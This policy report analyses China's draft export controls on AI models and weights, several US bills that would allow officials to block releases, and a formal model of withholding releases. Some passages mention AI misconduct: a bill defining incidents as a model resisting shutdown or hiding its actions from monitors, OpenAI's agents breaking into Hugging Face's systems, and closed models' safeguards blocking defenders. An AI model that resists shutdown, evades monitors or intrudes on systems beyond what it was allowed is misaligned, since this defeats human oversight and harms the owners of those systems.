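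On that wording, a laboratory can upload weights without filing, but it must file before it opens a chatbot to the Chinese public. Another company that downloads the weights and builds a public chatbot must file for its own service. This is an inference from the scope of the Measures, which do not mention weights.

Publishers have no filing duty, but the Chinese government could still stop a company from releasing weights "through legal or other means" (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Webster concludes that officials did not consider the risk of publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable, though they may not have looked closely at each one.

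### The summer's talks

Officials began discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models, open and closed, in June. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the Commerce Ministry led the talks, which included the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The options ranged from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that the talks covered models the companies had not yet released.

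Some of the officials' concerns had little to do with model releases. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that regulators also wanted to limit transfers of training data and to keep Western companies from buying China's best start-ups. They had just dealt with such a purchase, that of Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for $2–2.5 billion. According to the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang* (2026), Beijing opened an investigation within two weeks and in April 2026 ordered the parties to undo the deal, and Manus became independent again in August.

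The Manus case shows that a Chinese developer can't count on escaping Beijing's control by moving abroad, at least while it depends on technology developed in China. Manus wasn't responding to release licensing when it moved, since China had no such rule for AI models in 2025.

The talks probably also served as consultation on the October draft. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, says officials started on the draft in the first half of the year and consulted leading companies. Two lawyers who took part told the account that the technical limits for some AI entries had changed since the first version to keep up with the industry, and that the text included many of the companies' suggestions. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that industry participants had warned regulators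 about the effects of tighter controls.

### What the draft would control

China keeps a catalogue that lists technologies whose export it prohibits, followed by a larger number whose export it restricts. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the previous version, notes that the catalogue does not explain how officials review exports of the restricted technologies; other laws do.

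The draft would add 40 technologies, prohibiting 14 and restricting 26. The 40 include solar power and biomedicine as well as AI. The table shows the main AI entries, as given by the ministry, *Nanfengchuang* and Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which quotes the annex in Chinese.

| Technology | Condition | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Large models offered as a service | Trained on China's "core data" | Prohibited |
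| Large models offered as a service | Trained on "important data" | Restricted |
| Core technology of large models | At least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten | Restricted |
| Advanced agents | Able to split a task into 20 steps, run 60 agents at once or use 200 outside tools, with set success rates | Restricted |
| High-performing agents | Mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Prohibited |
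| Generating or altering malicious code with AI | | Prohibited |
| Finding software vulnerabilities with AI | | Restricted |
| AI chip design | 14 nanometres or below | Restricted |
| Computing clusters | More than 10,000 AI chips | Restricted |

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes a researcher as saying that "core large models" would be prohibited and "important large models" restricted. The distinction depends on a model's training data, not its capability. "Core data" is the strictest category in Chinese data law and covers information that bears on national security or the foundations of the economy. "Important data" is the category below it. A small model trained on core data would fall under the ban, while a far more capable model would need only a licence if its training data raised no concern.

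The limit of 10²⁶ training operations matches the one in the American diffusion rule of January 2025. By itself, it would cover few of the models that Chinese laboratories favour, which use only a small part of their network at a time. Under the American formula, a model with 50 billion active parameters would reach the limit after training on about 330 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion.

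The other two tests are more likely to matter. *Nanfengchuang* says Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's closed ERNIE 5.0 have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, but the magazine counts it among the world's top ten. Token Runner names no models because the ministry has named none.

A note in the annex defines the top ten by "mainstream public evaluations" at the time of export. Rankings differ between leaderboards, so a model could be eighth on one and fourteenth on another. A model's rank can also change without any action by the exporter. For example, an American release could push a Chinese model out of the top ten. Similarly, under the American rule, an open release from China could free some American models from control.

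### Which exports stay free

The draft licence requirement depends on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. In its questions and answers of 16 October, the Commerce Ministry excludes access to a restricted model through an API (a connection that lets other software send requests to the model), an app, a website or a hosted software product. It also excludes lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. Foreign customers could therefore keep using the best Chinese models as a service. The US order of June 2026 against Anthropic barred that kind of access.

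The controls cover models that run on servers abroad. If the servers belong to the Chinese company's own cloud, the licence can be automatic. If a foreign bank wanted a private copy of a restricted model, the exporter would need an ordinary licence, which officials could refuse.

The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers, including open weights. A new open-source release of restricted technology would need a licence, but the ministry says exporters could essentially go ahead as soon as they had filed. This is close to the notice requirement in the American encryption rule of 2000, but the American rule loosened a stricter one, while the Chinese draft would add a new duty for publishers.

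Automatic licences may not cover every open release. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) says they are for "eligible" exports, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) says that open-source exports "could qualify". They presumably would not help with prohibited technology, which can't be licensed for export.

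The entry on malicious code could be a serious problem for models that are good at hacking. A strong general-purpose model can write malicious code even though it is not published for that purpose. The published explanations do not make clear whether the entry covers such models or only specialised tools. If officials counted such a model as prohibited technology, the automatic licence would not help its publisher. If the entry covers only specialised tools, the best hacking models could still be published as ordinary open releases.

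### Registration since 16 October

One part of the proposal took effect on the day the ministries published it. Until the final catalogue is in force, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register the export on a Commerce Ministry website. Exporters decide for themselves whether they are covered. The requirement includes exports already under way. It applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The condition on foreign ownership or control would cover another deal like Meta's purchase of Manus.

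By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process, according to Yuyuan Tantian. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) translates the announcement as saying that the two companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese text, which refers less clearly to permission, says that they had gone through the registration formalities and completed the open-source release and overseas licensing. Token Runner stresses that registration is not a licence. This affects how the interim rule is classified, because a laboratory that only has to notify the ministry is not yet under release licensing as this report defines it.

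MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it, too, had registered. The registration covers some recent and some forthcoming models, according to Cailian Press's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), so MiniMax did not have to register each one separately at launch. A brokerage analyst told the news service that foreign customers who had worried about the legal status of Chinese models would now trust them more. The founder of an AI start-up said that smaller companies had been cautious abroad because they had to guess where the limits were.

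Six days is fast for a new procedure, but the two companies are not a fair sample, because both are leading companies that officials had good reason to please. Small laboratories may wait longer or face more questions. The two lawyers who helped with the consultation still wanted clearer instructions on how to comply.

The ministries had not issued a final catalogue by 28 October. On 2 November, China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026), written for foreign businesses, still described the controls as proposals. The public consultation ended on 15 November. If the ministries have published a final version since then, it has attracted little attention.

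### How the draft would treat one laboratory

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou published a model in 2025 and has now finished a better one, with 1.8 trillion parameters and 3 × 10²⁵ training operations. The new model ranks sixth in the world. It is below the limits on size and training, and the laboratory used no sensitive data, so only the ranking makes it restricted.

| What the laboratory wants to do | Until the final catalogue takes effect | Under the draft catalogue |
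|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model online | Nothing | Nothing |
| Publish the new model's weights | Register | Get an automatic licence |
| Sell foreigners access to the new model through an API | Nothing | Nothing |
| Run the new model on its own cloud in Singapore | Possibly register | Probably get an automatic licence |
| Give a private copy to a bank in Singapore | Register | Get an ordinary licence |

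The laboratory might not need a licence to supply the bank if it waited. Once rivals released five better models, its own would drop to eleventh place and the restriction would lapse. At the pace of releases in 2026, that could take only a few months, though the bank would then get an older model. A model with more than 2 trillion parameters would still be restricted, because its size does not change. The ministry says it will remove outdated technology from the catalogue, but the laboratory cannot control when.

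It could also publish the new model's weights and let the bank download them. It would then need a licence that officials grant automatically instead of one they might refuse. The American diffusion rule created the same odd incentive to publish weights.

### Publish early, apply or sell access

A laboratory gains little by rushing to publish before the catalogue is final, because it has to register in the meantime and would get an automatic licence afterwards. Rushing makes sense only if the laboratory fears that the final terms will be harsher.

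Suppose that publishing a model is worth $50 million more to the laboratory than keeping it closed, and that publishing two months early costs $10 million in unfinished testing and lost sales. Publishing early is worthwhile if the laboratory thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the final rule will block the release. Nothing in the draft suggests that the chance is that high for most models. It may be that high for a model that might count as prohibited technology, but its owner could not legally publish it without registering with the ministry that proposed the ban.

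Applying for an ordinary licence makes sense for a laboratory when a customer needs a private copy and will pay enough to justify the wait. The catalogue does not explain the review, so the laboratory can't tell from it how long the wait would be. A foreign customer who dislikes the uncertainty may choose a model already available for download.

Selling access to a model is the simplest option legally, but it takes a lot of computing power. The American rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad makes computing power harder to get and reduces the value of Beijing's automatic licences for Chinese clouds in other countries. The rule pushes laboratories that are short of chips towards publishing their weights, and the draft catalogue does little to discourage this.

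### GLM-5.3 and other releases near the draft

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later, about seven weeks before the ministries announced the draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The article's headline makes the model's release and the draft look simultaneous. Because the weights were already public, they would be outside the controls.

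Neither Z.ai's release nor Moonshot's is good evidence of a rush to publish before the new rule. Z.ai was among the companies officials had consulted over the summer, so it may have known the rule was coming, but it held back its finished weights for two weeks, which a company in a rush would be unlikely to do. The date also fits Z.ai's usual pace, since GLM-5.2 had come out in mid-June. Moonshot also released Kimi K3's weights during the talks, only 11 days after launching the model, but it had little reason to wait longer.

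Registration began on the day the rule was announced, which left no time after the announcement to avoid it. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered instead of holding back their releases, which suggests that they did not find the duty very burdensome. MiniMax also registered models it had already released. If their weights were public, it may have done this to cover private licences abroad or to be safe.

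GLM-5.3 is also the best evidence of how much danger Beijing will accept in an open model. Anthropic tested whether models could turn known flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded completely in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for the closed Claude Mythos Preview. It trailed by more in other results. CAISI found that GLM-5.3 was the strongest open-weight model it had evaluated for hacking, but about four months behind the best American models overall. Z.ai said the model's hacking skills had grown faster than it expected in the last phase of training. Chinese officials still allowed the release of the weights, and seven weeks later they proposed controls on this kind of skill.

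### Charging for weights

Webster says that open releases bring Chinese companies benefits including publicity, investors and talent, and may also lead to revenue. Investors will want that revenue. MiniMax already answers to shareholders in Hong Kong, and DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October from Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

A laboratory that wants to charge for weights could sell private copies or publish the weights under terms that require some users to pay. Moonshot published K3 under terms that require large hosting companies to make a separate agreement. The draft would favour Moonshot's approach, because a private copy of a restricted model needs an ordinary export licence, while published weights become public technology, and collecting fees for their use later should not bring them back under export control.

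The draft's effect on open releases depends largely on what the ministry accepts as open source. If the ministry read the term as strictly as the European Commission does, a model on K3's terms might need an ordinary licence before publication, and laboratories would have to choose between charging fees and using the easier procedure. MiniMax registered both open releases and overseas licensing, so it seems to want both options.

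### Whether Beijing is closing its models

*Nanfengchuang* interprets the draft as the start of a phase in which "technological sovereignty" comes first. It connects the new catalogue with a regulation on overseas investment that took effect on 1 July. It says the regulation controls where AI companies and their owners can go, and the catalogue lists the technology they may not take with them. People who expect Beijing to close its models can also cite the summer's talks, in which officials considered keeping the most capable ones in China.

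*China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) argues instead that Beijing wants its models to spread but also wants to control how the underlying technology travels. Yuyuan Tantian also rejects the idea that China is closing off its AI, noting that the ministry explained what it would leave alone in more detail than what it would control. The account has reason to reassure foreign customers, so its opinion is weak evidence. The draft's terms are better evidence, because Beijing would not offer automatic licences for open releases if it wanted to stop them, or have exempted APIs if it wanted to keep foreigners away from its best models.

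Yuyuan Tantian also argues that open weights make it easier to check models for danger. Training a top model takes tens of thousands of chips, but testing one takes far fewer, so governments and researchers who could never build such a model can still test it. This is true, and it is a reasonable answer to the idea that only the leading laboratories can judge the risks. But outsiders can usually begin testing only after publication, when it is too late to withdraw the model. The automatic licence does not fix this unless officials test the model before release, and "automatic" suggests that they won't.

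Webster, writing two months before the draft, thought Beijing had not decided how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping had called for open source and sharing, but also for stronger measures against losing control of AI. Some observers expect the Communist Party to restrict open models once dissidents can use them. Webster doubts this, because the state already monitors the platforms a dissident would need to reach the public, and the most capable models can require millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks officials are more likely to act when open models threaten Chinese computer networks.

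The draft supports Webster's guess about what worries Beijing, since the ministry's first reason for controlling AI was the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, defence and government systems. As written, the draft is better described as supervised openness, but officials could later close the models without a new system. They could drop open source from the list of exports that qualify for automatic licences, or tell a laboratory not to publish. Outsiders might notice only that a leading Chinese laboratory had begun, like Meta, to publish its second-best model instead of its best.

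### The September dialogue with Washington

In September the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to AsiaOne. They have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons. The Commerce Ministry said in October that China wanted to work with other countries to address the spread of dangerous AI technology and the risk of losing control of it.

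An incident channel would be useful if a Chinese open model attacked American networks, or if an American laboratory's agents broke into Chinese systems the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face's. It could also be used to pass on foreign testers' warnings before a release like K3's, which only Beijing could have delayed. But it is doubtful that either government would act on the other's warning, since each could suspect the other of trying to slow a competitor. Neither government is reported to have committed, in the dialogue, to common tests or to holding back a model that fails them.

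The ministry promises more help with technology exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China proposed in 2025. The American diffusion rule similarly favoured companies from 18 partner countries. Easier access to Chinese technology could give governments that are choosing which country's models to build on a reason to join the organization.

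## Bills for approval before release in the United States

China's draft would require a licence before a laboratory publishes a top model's weights. Most of the bills that members of the US Congress proposed in 2026 would instead let a developer release a model without permission, but officials or a court could stop it if they found a serious enough danger. None of these bills has become law. California's SB 1047 of 2024, which raised many of the same questions about open weights, did not become law either.

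### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer had to write a safety protocol, protect the weights from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. It could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer judged this risk itself and did not need an official's approval to release the model, but the state attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules.

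Publishers of open weights worried most about what other people would do with their models, because the original developer had to take reasonable care that modified versions were safe too. Another company took over the duties only if its fine-tuning cost more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. If a customer spent $2 million on removing the safeguards, the original developer was still responsible for having taken reasonable care to prevent that.

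The shutdown duty raised a similar worry about copies on other people's computers. Wiener amended the bill so that the duty applied only to copies the developer controlled. A publisher could then comply, but the duty did not cover weights that others had already downloaded.

Opponents included Meta, OpenAI and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who argued that the bill would hurt open-source developers and academic research. Wiener answered that a company able to spend $100 million on training could afford safety tests. He also pointed out that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving to another state.

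Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous. DeepSeek-V3 came out three months later and showed how capable a smaller training run could make a model. It was trained with about a thirtieth of the computation in the bill's threshold. In 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents.

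### Four federal proposals

The main federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill went to two House committees on 23 July. Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) the same day.

The other two proposals came in the autumn. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a ban on superintelligent AI on 3 September. On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had shown to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's terms. Anthropic based the draft on a framework it had published in June, and Quartz (2026) gives the framework's thresholds.

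| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger companies | Companies that host a model with over $100 million in computing costs and earn at least $500 million a year from it | In the June framework, models over 10²⁵ operations from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | Anyone developing advanced AI |
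| What triggers review | A new model or a substantial change; continuous assessment of the largest developers | A dangerous incident | Periodic outside evaluation | All advanced development |
| Who may block, and on what showing | The Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk | The Homeland Security Secretary, on finding that an incident has occurred | A federal court, if Commerce shows an imminent risk of mass injury or over $1 billion in damage | The law itself bans superintelligence; a new agency reviews other models |
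| Open weights | Publishing weights can count as a substantial change | Publishing alone is not covered, but officials can change the definitions | Press accounts mention no separate rule | No separate rule in the sponsors' summary |
| Foreign models offered in the US | Covered above the threshold | Covered if hosted and above the revenue limit | Press accounts mention no exemption | Covered, with treaties and export controls to restrain development abroad |

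Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that senators were also negotiating a draft bill that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a power to block unsafe models. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled by the end of September.

### What the FRONTIER Act would ask of a publisher

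Under the bill, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on it and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need continuous assessment by an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online essay about the bill, puts roughly five companies in this last group.

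Revenue from outside AI also counts, including Meta's advertising revenue. A start-up that gives away its weights may never earn enough to need a licensed evaluator, however capable its models are. This spares the publishers least able to afford a review, but their weights are as hard to recall as Meta's.

Publishing the weights of a model that a company already sells as a service can count as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new risk assessment. The bill grew out of a June draft that let developers publish their report when they deployed a new or substantially modified model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. With that timing, officials might first hear of a small publisher's release on the day it became irreversible.

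The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order of up to 45 days, based on a preliminary judgement. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Even without renewal, the two orders could suspend a model for up to 135 days, longer than a typical closed model's 120-day lead over open ones.

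An order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. A laboratory that had already published the weights would have to take them down, and a cloud company working with it would probably have to stop serving the model. Someone unconnected to the laboratory who had downloaded the weights before the order could apparently go on using them. The clause on later models would probably not stop a Chinese laboratory that distilled the model without permission, because it would be hard to show that the laboratory was acting together with the developer.

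The bill has no exemption for foreign developers. It covers companies "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which would include Moonshot when it sells to Americans. The compute threshold limits the bill's coverage more. Under the formula in the 2025 export rule, a model the size of Muse Spark Open would reach the threshold only after training on about 400 trillion tokens, 27 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. The bill also counts compute used for reinforcement learning, which brings models closer to the threshold. Even so, the strongest open models, both American and Chinese, could well fall below it. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it.

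The bill is unclear on whether a model's risk should be judged against what other models already offer. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons only if that help is "not publicly available", so a laboratory could argue that its release adds no risk when a free Chinese model already gives the same help. But a separate exception for public information requires a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that Congress would not accept another AI model's availability as a justification. If the laboratory's argument succeeded, each strong Chinese release would make it harder to block an American one, as under the 2025 rule's moving threshold.

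FRONTIER would also bar officials, including the president, from restricting a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. An order like the one of June 2026 against Anthropic would need written reasons, a hearing and an expiry date. The government could still try to avoid the procedure by citing a smaller danger, since the limit applies only to catastrophic risks.

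### Switching off a model after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large hosting companies to be able to stop a model, and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order them to do so after an incident. It would not require a review before release. Incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through behaviour nobody intended. A criminal who deliberately used a model to attack a hospital would not clearly trigger this power, because the model would be doing what its user wanted.

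The bill would not cover a laboratory that only uploads weights, because a covered company must also offer the model through a hosted service. The Secretary would update the definitions each year, considering, among other things, how developers make weights available. The law could therefore be extended to such laboratories later without a new vote in Congress.

The bill requires companies that publish weights and also sell access to keep the ability to "shut down" the technology. Unlike SB 1047, it does not limit this duty to copies under the developer's control. If officials read the duty as covering every copy, a company earning over $500 million from a model could not legally publish its weights. A sensible rule would limit the duty to the company's own service, which Congress could do by copying Wiener's amendment to SB 1047.

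### Anthropic's draft and the role of the court

Anthropic published its framework on 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off foreigners' access. The framework asked Congress to give the government power to block or delay dangerous releases, but the October draft made that power hard to use. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court for an order and make a detailed case of its own. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

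The court would also have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety group, noted that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model on the market. That omission is serious for open-weight models, because developers cannot recall weights once they have published them.

Timing would matter as much as the legal test. Evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk, but a laboratory can upload model weights in a few minutes. Unless the laboratory agreed to wait or a court acted very quickly, the weights could be public before the case began.

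Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves. Laboratories could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. FRONTIER requires evaluators to get a licence and lets officials revoke it.

Both proposals would override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53. FRONTIER's override specifically covers state rules that require approval before release, so California could not enact its own release licence. Anthropic's draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI rules "too blunt", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

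Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates reacted angrily to the draft and that Anthropic promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal lobbying, as saying that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz thought that offering such weak terms, even as a starting point, was a bad sign. Hashim considers the draft better than FRONTIER on company security and on AI systems that escape containment.

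### The superintelligence ban

The Sanders and Casar bill goes much further. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a process for reviewing models. After the pause, that review could work as a release licence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors had not published the full text when they announced the bill, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described its support in Congress as unclear.

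The summary defines superintelligence partly as matching human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which could arguably describe some models already on sale. The definition also includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level. That part would most affect publishers of weights, who can't stop users from retraining a model.

The pause would apply to American laboratories immediately, but foreign ones would stop only if the planned treaties and export controls worked. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese laboratories are seven months behind. If they kept up their pace and the agency took a year to set up, they would be about five months ahead by then. They might also slow down, because some of them distil American models. The sponsors may accept the risk of falling behind because they believe nobody could control a superintelligence, whichever country built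 it.

### A safe harbour for publishing weights

All four proposals would restrain releases. In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Gupta, Fuller and Speer instead suggest a reward for publishing. They argue that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are occasional and voluntary, so nobody can plan around them. They also note that the leading American laboratories want protection from antitrust law, which restricts agreements among competitors, so they can cooperate against security threats and distillation.

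The institute proposes a trade. A laboratory that wanted the protection would have to:

- commit to publishing capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule;
- have an independent evaluator assess each model's risks;
- publish the weights once the model passed.

The plan would require outside approval before publication, but only for laboratories that chose to join. Others could still publish without approval or keep their models closed.

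Whether a laboratory joined would depend on how much profit it had to give up. Suppose a model earns $20 million a month in profit for a year, and publishing it would cut that to $5 million a month. Publishing after six months would cost the laboratory $90 million, and after nine months $45 million. If the protection removed a 5% chance of losing a $1 billion antitrust case, it would be worth about $50 million, so the laboratory would accept the nine-month schedule and reject the six-month one.

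A nine-month-old model might not win many customers back from China. Open models trail closed ones by about four months, so it would be roughly five months behind the best open models at release. Some customers would still choose it because they distrust Chinese suppliers or want a dependable release schedule. Releasing open models early enough to compete would cost laboratories far more, and Congress would have to offer them more in return.

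Meta and Nvidia already publish weights, so the safe harbour would partly reward them for what they do anyway. It could have more effect on Anthropic, which has the most to gain from cooperation against distillation and earns its money by selling access. But such a laboratory would have little reason to make a model safe enough to pass the evaluation if it could withhold a failed model and keep its legal protection. The law could prevent this by withdrawing the protection from a laboratory that went too long without an open release. Chinese publishers would be unaffected, since they have little use for American antitrust protection.

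### Whether weights are speech

A law that made publishers wait for approval could face a challenge under the First Amendment. In Bernstein's encryption case, two appeals court judges treated source code as speech, but that opinion is not a precedent. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. People can read source code and learn an idea from it, whereas weights are mostly useful for running the model. A publisher could answer that researchers study weights to learn how models work and express their findings by modifying the weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but thinks Congress should build speech protections into any licensing law anyway.

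Including these procedural protections seems wise, because they are a small burden compared with losing the whole law in court. The judges in Bernstein's case described them as a short deadline for the official decision, prompt court review, and a duty on the government to go to court and prove its case. Mark and Scher think approval rules with such procedures would probably survive a court challenge even if model weights counted as speech.

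FRONTIER would meet these conditions only in part. The Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of a developer's request for a hearing and would carry the burden of proof at that hearing. But the developer would have to start any court case. It could argue immediately that the law was unconstitutional, but it could not challenge a provisional order on ordinary grounds until a final order replaced it. Anthropic's draft comes closer to what the judges wanted because the government would have to go to court before it could block anything. Critics disliked that requirement most, but it may be the easiest part of the draft to defend if weights are speech. The First Amendment would not require the draft's one-sided list of harms, so Congress could tell the court to weigh the danger to the public as well.

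The sponsors' summary of the Sanders and Casar bill gives no fixed end date for the pause. If the pause covered publishing model weights and a court treated weights as speech, the lack of a deadline would be a legal weakness.

Restrictions on research papers would face a stricter test than restrictions on weights. Mark and Scher believe the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety before it could classify AI research. A laboratory forbidden to publish a model could therefore often still publish its methods, which would help a foreign competitor much less than the weights would.

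### Why an agency may need Congress

Existing law gives no agency a general power to license AI releases within the United States. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic and political importance. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Mark and Scher conclude that approval rules for AI would need new legislation.

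In the summer of 2026, the government did not test whether existing law allowed it to block a purely domestic release. Its order against Anthropic relied on export law, and OpenAI accepted a limited release without a legal order. If a laboratory had refused a purely domestic request to hold back a model, officials would have had to find a law that allowed them to stop it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the administration for effectively shutting down Anthropic's models without a public explanation.

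The agency would still be slow under a new statute. FRONTIER would give the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules, with time for public comment. Any later change to the compute threshold could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Open models could catch up with today's closed ones in less time than that. Congress could let officials act sooner in emergencies, as FRONTIER does, but an agency that uses emergency orders for ordinary updates is likely to lose in court.

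Mark and Scher also advise Congress to specify what a laboratory is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A law might let a publisher release its weights if officials did not respond within 30 days, as exporters of encryption could after 2000, or it might forbid release until officials approved. Even with identical tests, a slow agency would delay the publisher by 30 days under the first law and indefinitely under the second.

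## Formal models of withholding and competing governments

A law that lets officials hold back an AI model is useful only if the delay affects dangerous users more than it affects everyone else. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, built a mathematical model of that question. It starts with a laboratory that already has a model useful for both attack and defence, and compares four ways of releasing it:

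- controlled access through a hosted service;
- a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get the model early and the public gets the weights later;
- immediate publication of the weights with default safeguards;
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions.

Commey divides users into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can find substitutes for a withheld model, for example by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model or downloading a foreign one. Opportunistic misusers use only what is easy to get. Defenders, such as volunteers who maintain open-source software, want to find and fix flaws, and can also look for substitutes.

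### Whom restriction delays

Commey assumes that each group has a constant chance of finding an adequate substitute at any moment, so a group that finds substitutes at a rate of λ a year waits an average of 1/λ years. The baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 13 and 17 months. These rates are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

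To compare the two groups, Commey adds up the time each would have access under restriction, counting later years for less. If ρ is the yearly discount rate, access that begins after T years is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging over all possible waits gives

A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

Discounted access, A, rises with λ, the rate at which a group finds substitutes, so under restriction adversaries get more access than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster. Out of a possible 2.86 discounted years at the baseline discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 and defenders get 1.90, a difference of only about two months.

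At the same rates, adversaries have a 61% chance of having found a substitute after a year of restriction, and defenders have a 50% chance. Publishing the weights on the first day would have raised both to 100%, so defenders would have gained more (50 percentage points) than adversaries (39). If defenders are the quicker group, adversaries gain more from publication. With rates of 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries' chances as to defenders'. Opportunistic misusers gain almost the full 100 points in either case, because they had little chance of finding a substitute.

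Restrictions slowed the defenders responding to the July break-in at Hugging Face. The company's staff wanted to use AI models to analyse the record of the attack, but safeguards on commercial closed models blocked requests that contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. This single incident doesn't show how often safeguards obstruct defenders or how often defenders can find a substitute in an emergency.

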